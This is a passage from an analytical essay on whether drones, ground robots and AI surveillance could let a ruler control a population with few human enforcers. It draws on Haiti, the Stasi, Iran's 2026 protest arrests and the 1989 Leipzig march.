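Haiti is a harder case than an unarmed city because the gangs have thousands of guns, but an easier one because many residents hate the gangs and want the government to return. A president who used drones against his own capital would face no armed opponents but would have little goodwill. His drones could make it very dangerous to gather in a square, as rifles did in Amritsar, but they couldn't make anyone go to work or pay taxes. Ground robots might do more, since they can stay at a checkpoint or in a building. They have begun to hold parts of the Ukrainian front, but nobody has yet used them to police a city for months at a time.

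### Surveillance in place of numbers

A ruler who knows who organises protests can send a few machines to the organisers' homes instead of sending many to confront the crowd. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16 million, or nearly six per 1,000. It also had at least 170,000 informants. Software that reads messages, recognises faces and listens to calls could do much of the Stasi's work with a small staff. Surveillance could reduce the number of enforcers a ruler needs by more than any improvement in the machines would.

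Iran's government has already relied on the threat of punishment to keep people off the streets after the killings. By 28 January, according to the rights group that the Home Office bulletin cites, the authorities had arrested 42,324 people and summoned another 11,026 for questioning. A summons takes few officers, because the person comes to the police. Reuters reports that intelligence officers also threatened a student in Istanbul, where no patrol could reach her, by visiting her family in Iran. The UN mission's later report records at least 29 executions linked to the protests, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). State media have also broadcast forced confessions.

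The number of arrests is uncertain. Anadolu Agency's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026) reports that the chief gave a total of only 6,000 in September, while the UN mission refers to tens of thousands of detentions. Even the lower figure would be a lot of work for a small unit. If the president's 1,000 machines formed 100 teams and each team arrested one person a day, they would need 14 months to make the 42,324 arrests that the rights group recorded in Iran in one month. Somebody would also have to guard, feed and question the prisoners.

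Mistakes would use up much of that capacity. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 of the country's 10 million people organise protests, and a surveillance system identifies 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,900 organisers and 99,900 other people, so only 9% of the people it flagged would be organisers. A ruler who only wants to frighten people may not care. But people have less reason to stay at home if doing so barely reduces the chance that the police will come for them. Better data on each person would reduce the errors, and an AI system could combine many weak clues, so this limit may not last.

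Surveillance also can't replace the willingness to use force. The Stasi knew that a large march was coming in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen. About 70,000 people marched, far more than expected. Local officials asked Berlin for instructions, received none in time and let the march go ahead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The militiamen had doubts, and some had refused to report for duty. Machines would have had no such doubts, but they would still have needed an order, and nobody wanted to give one.
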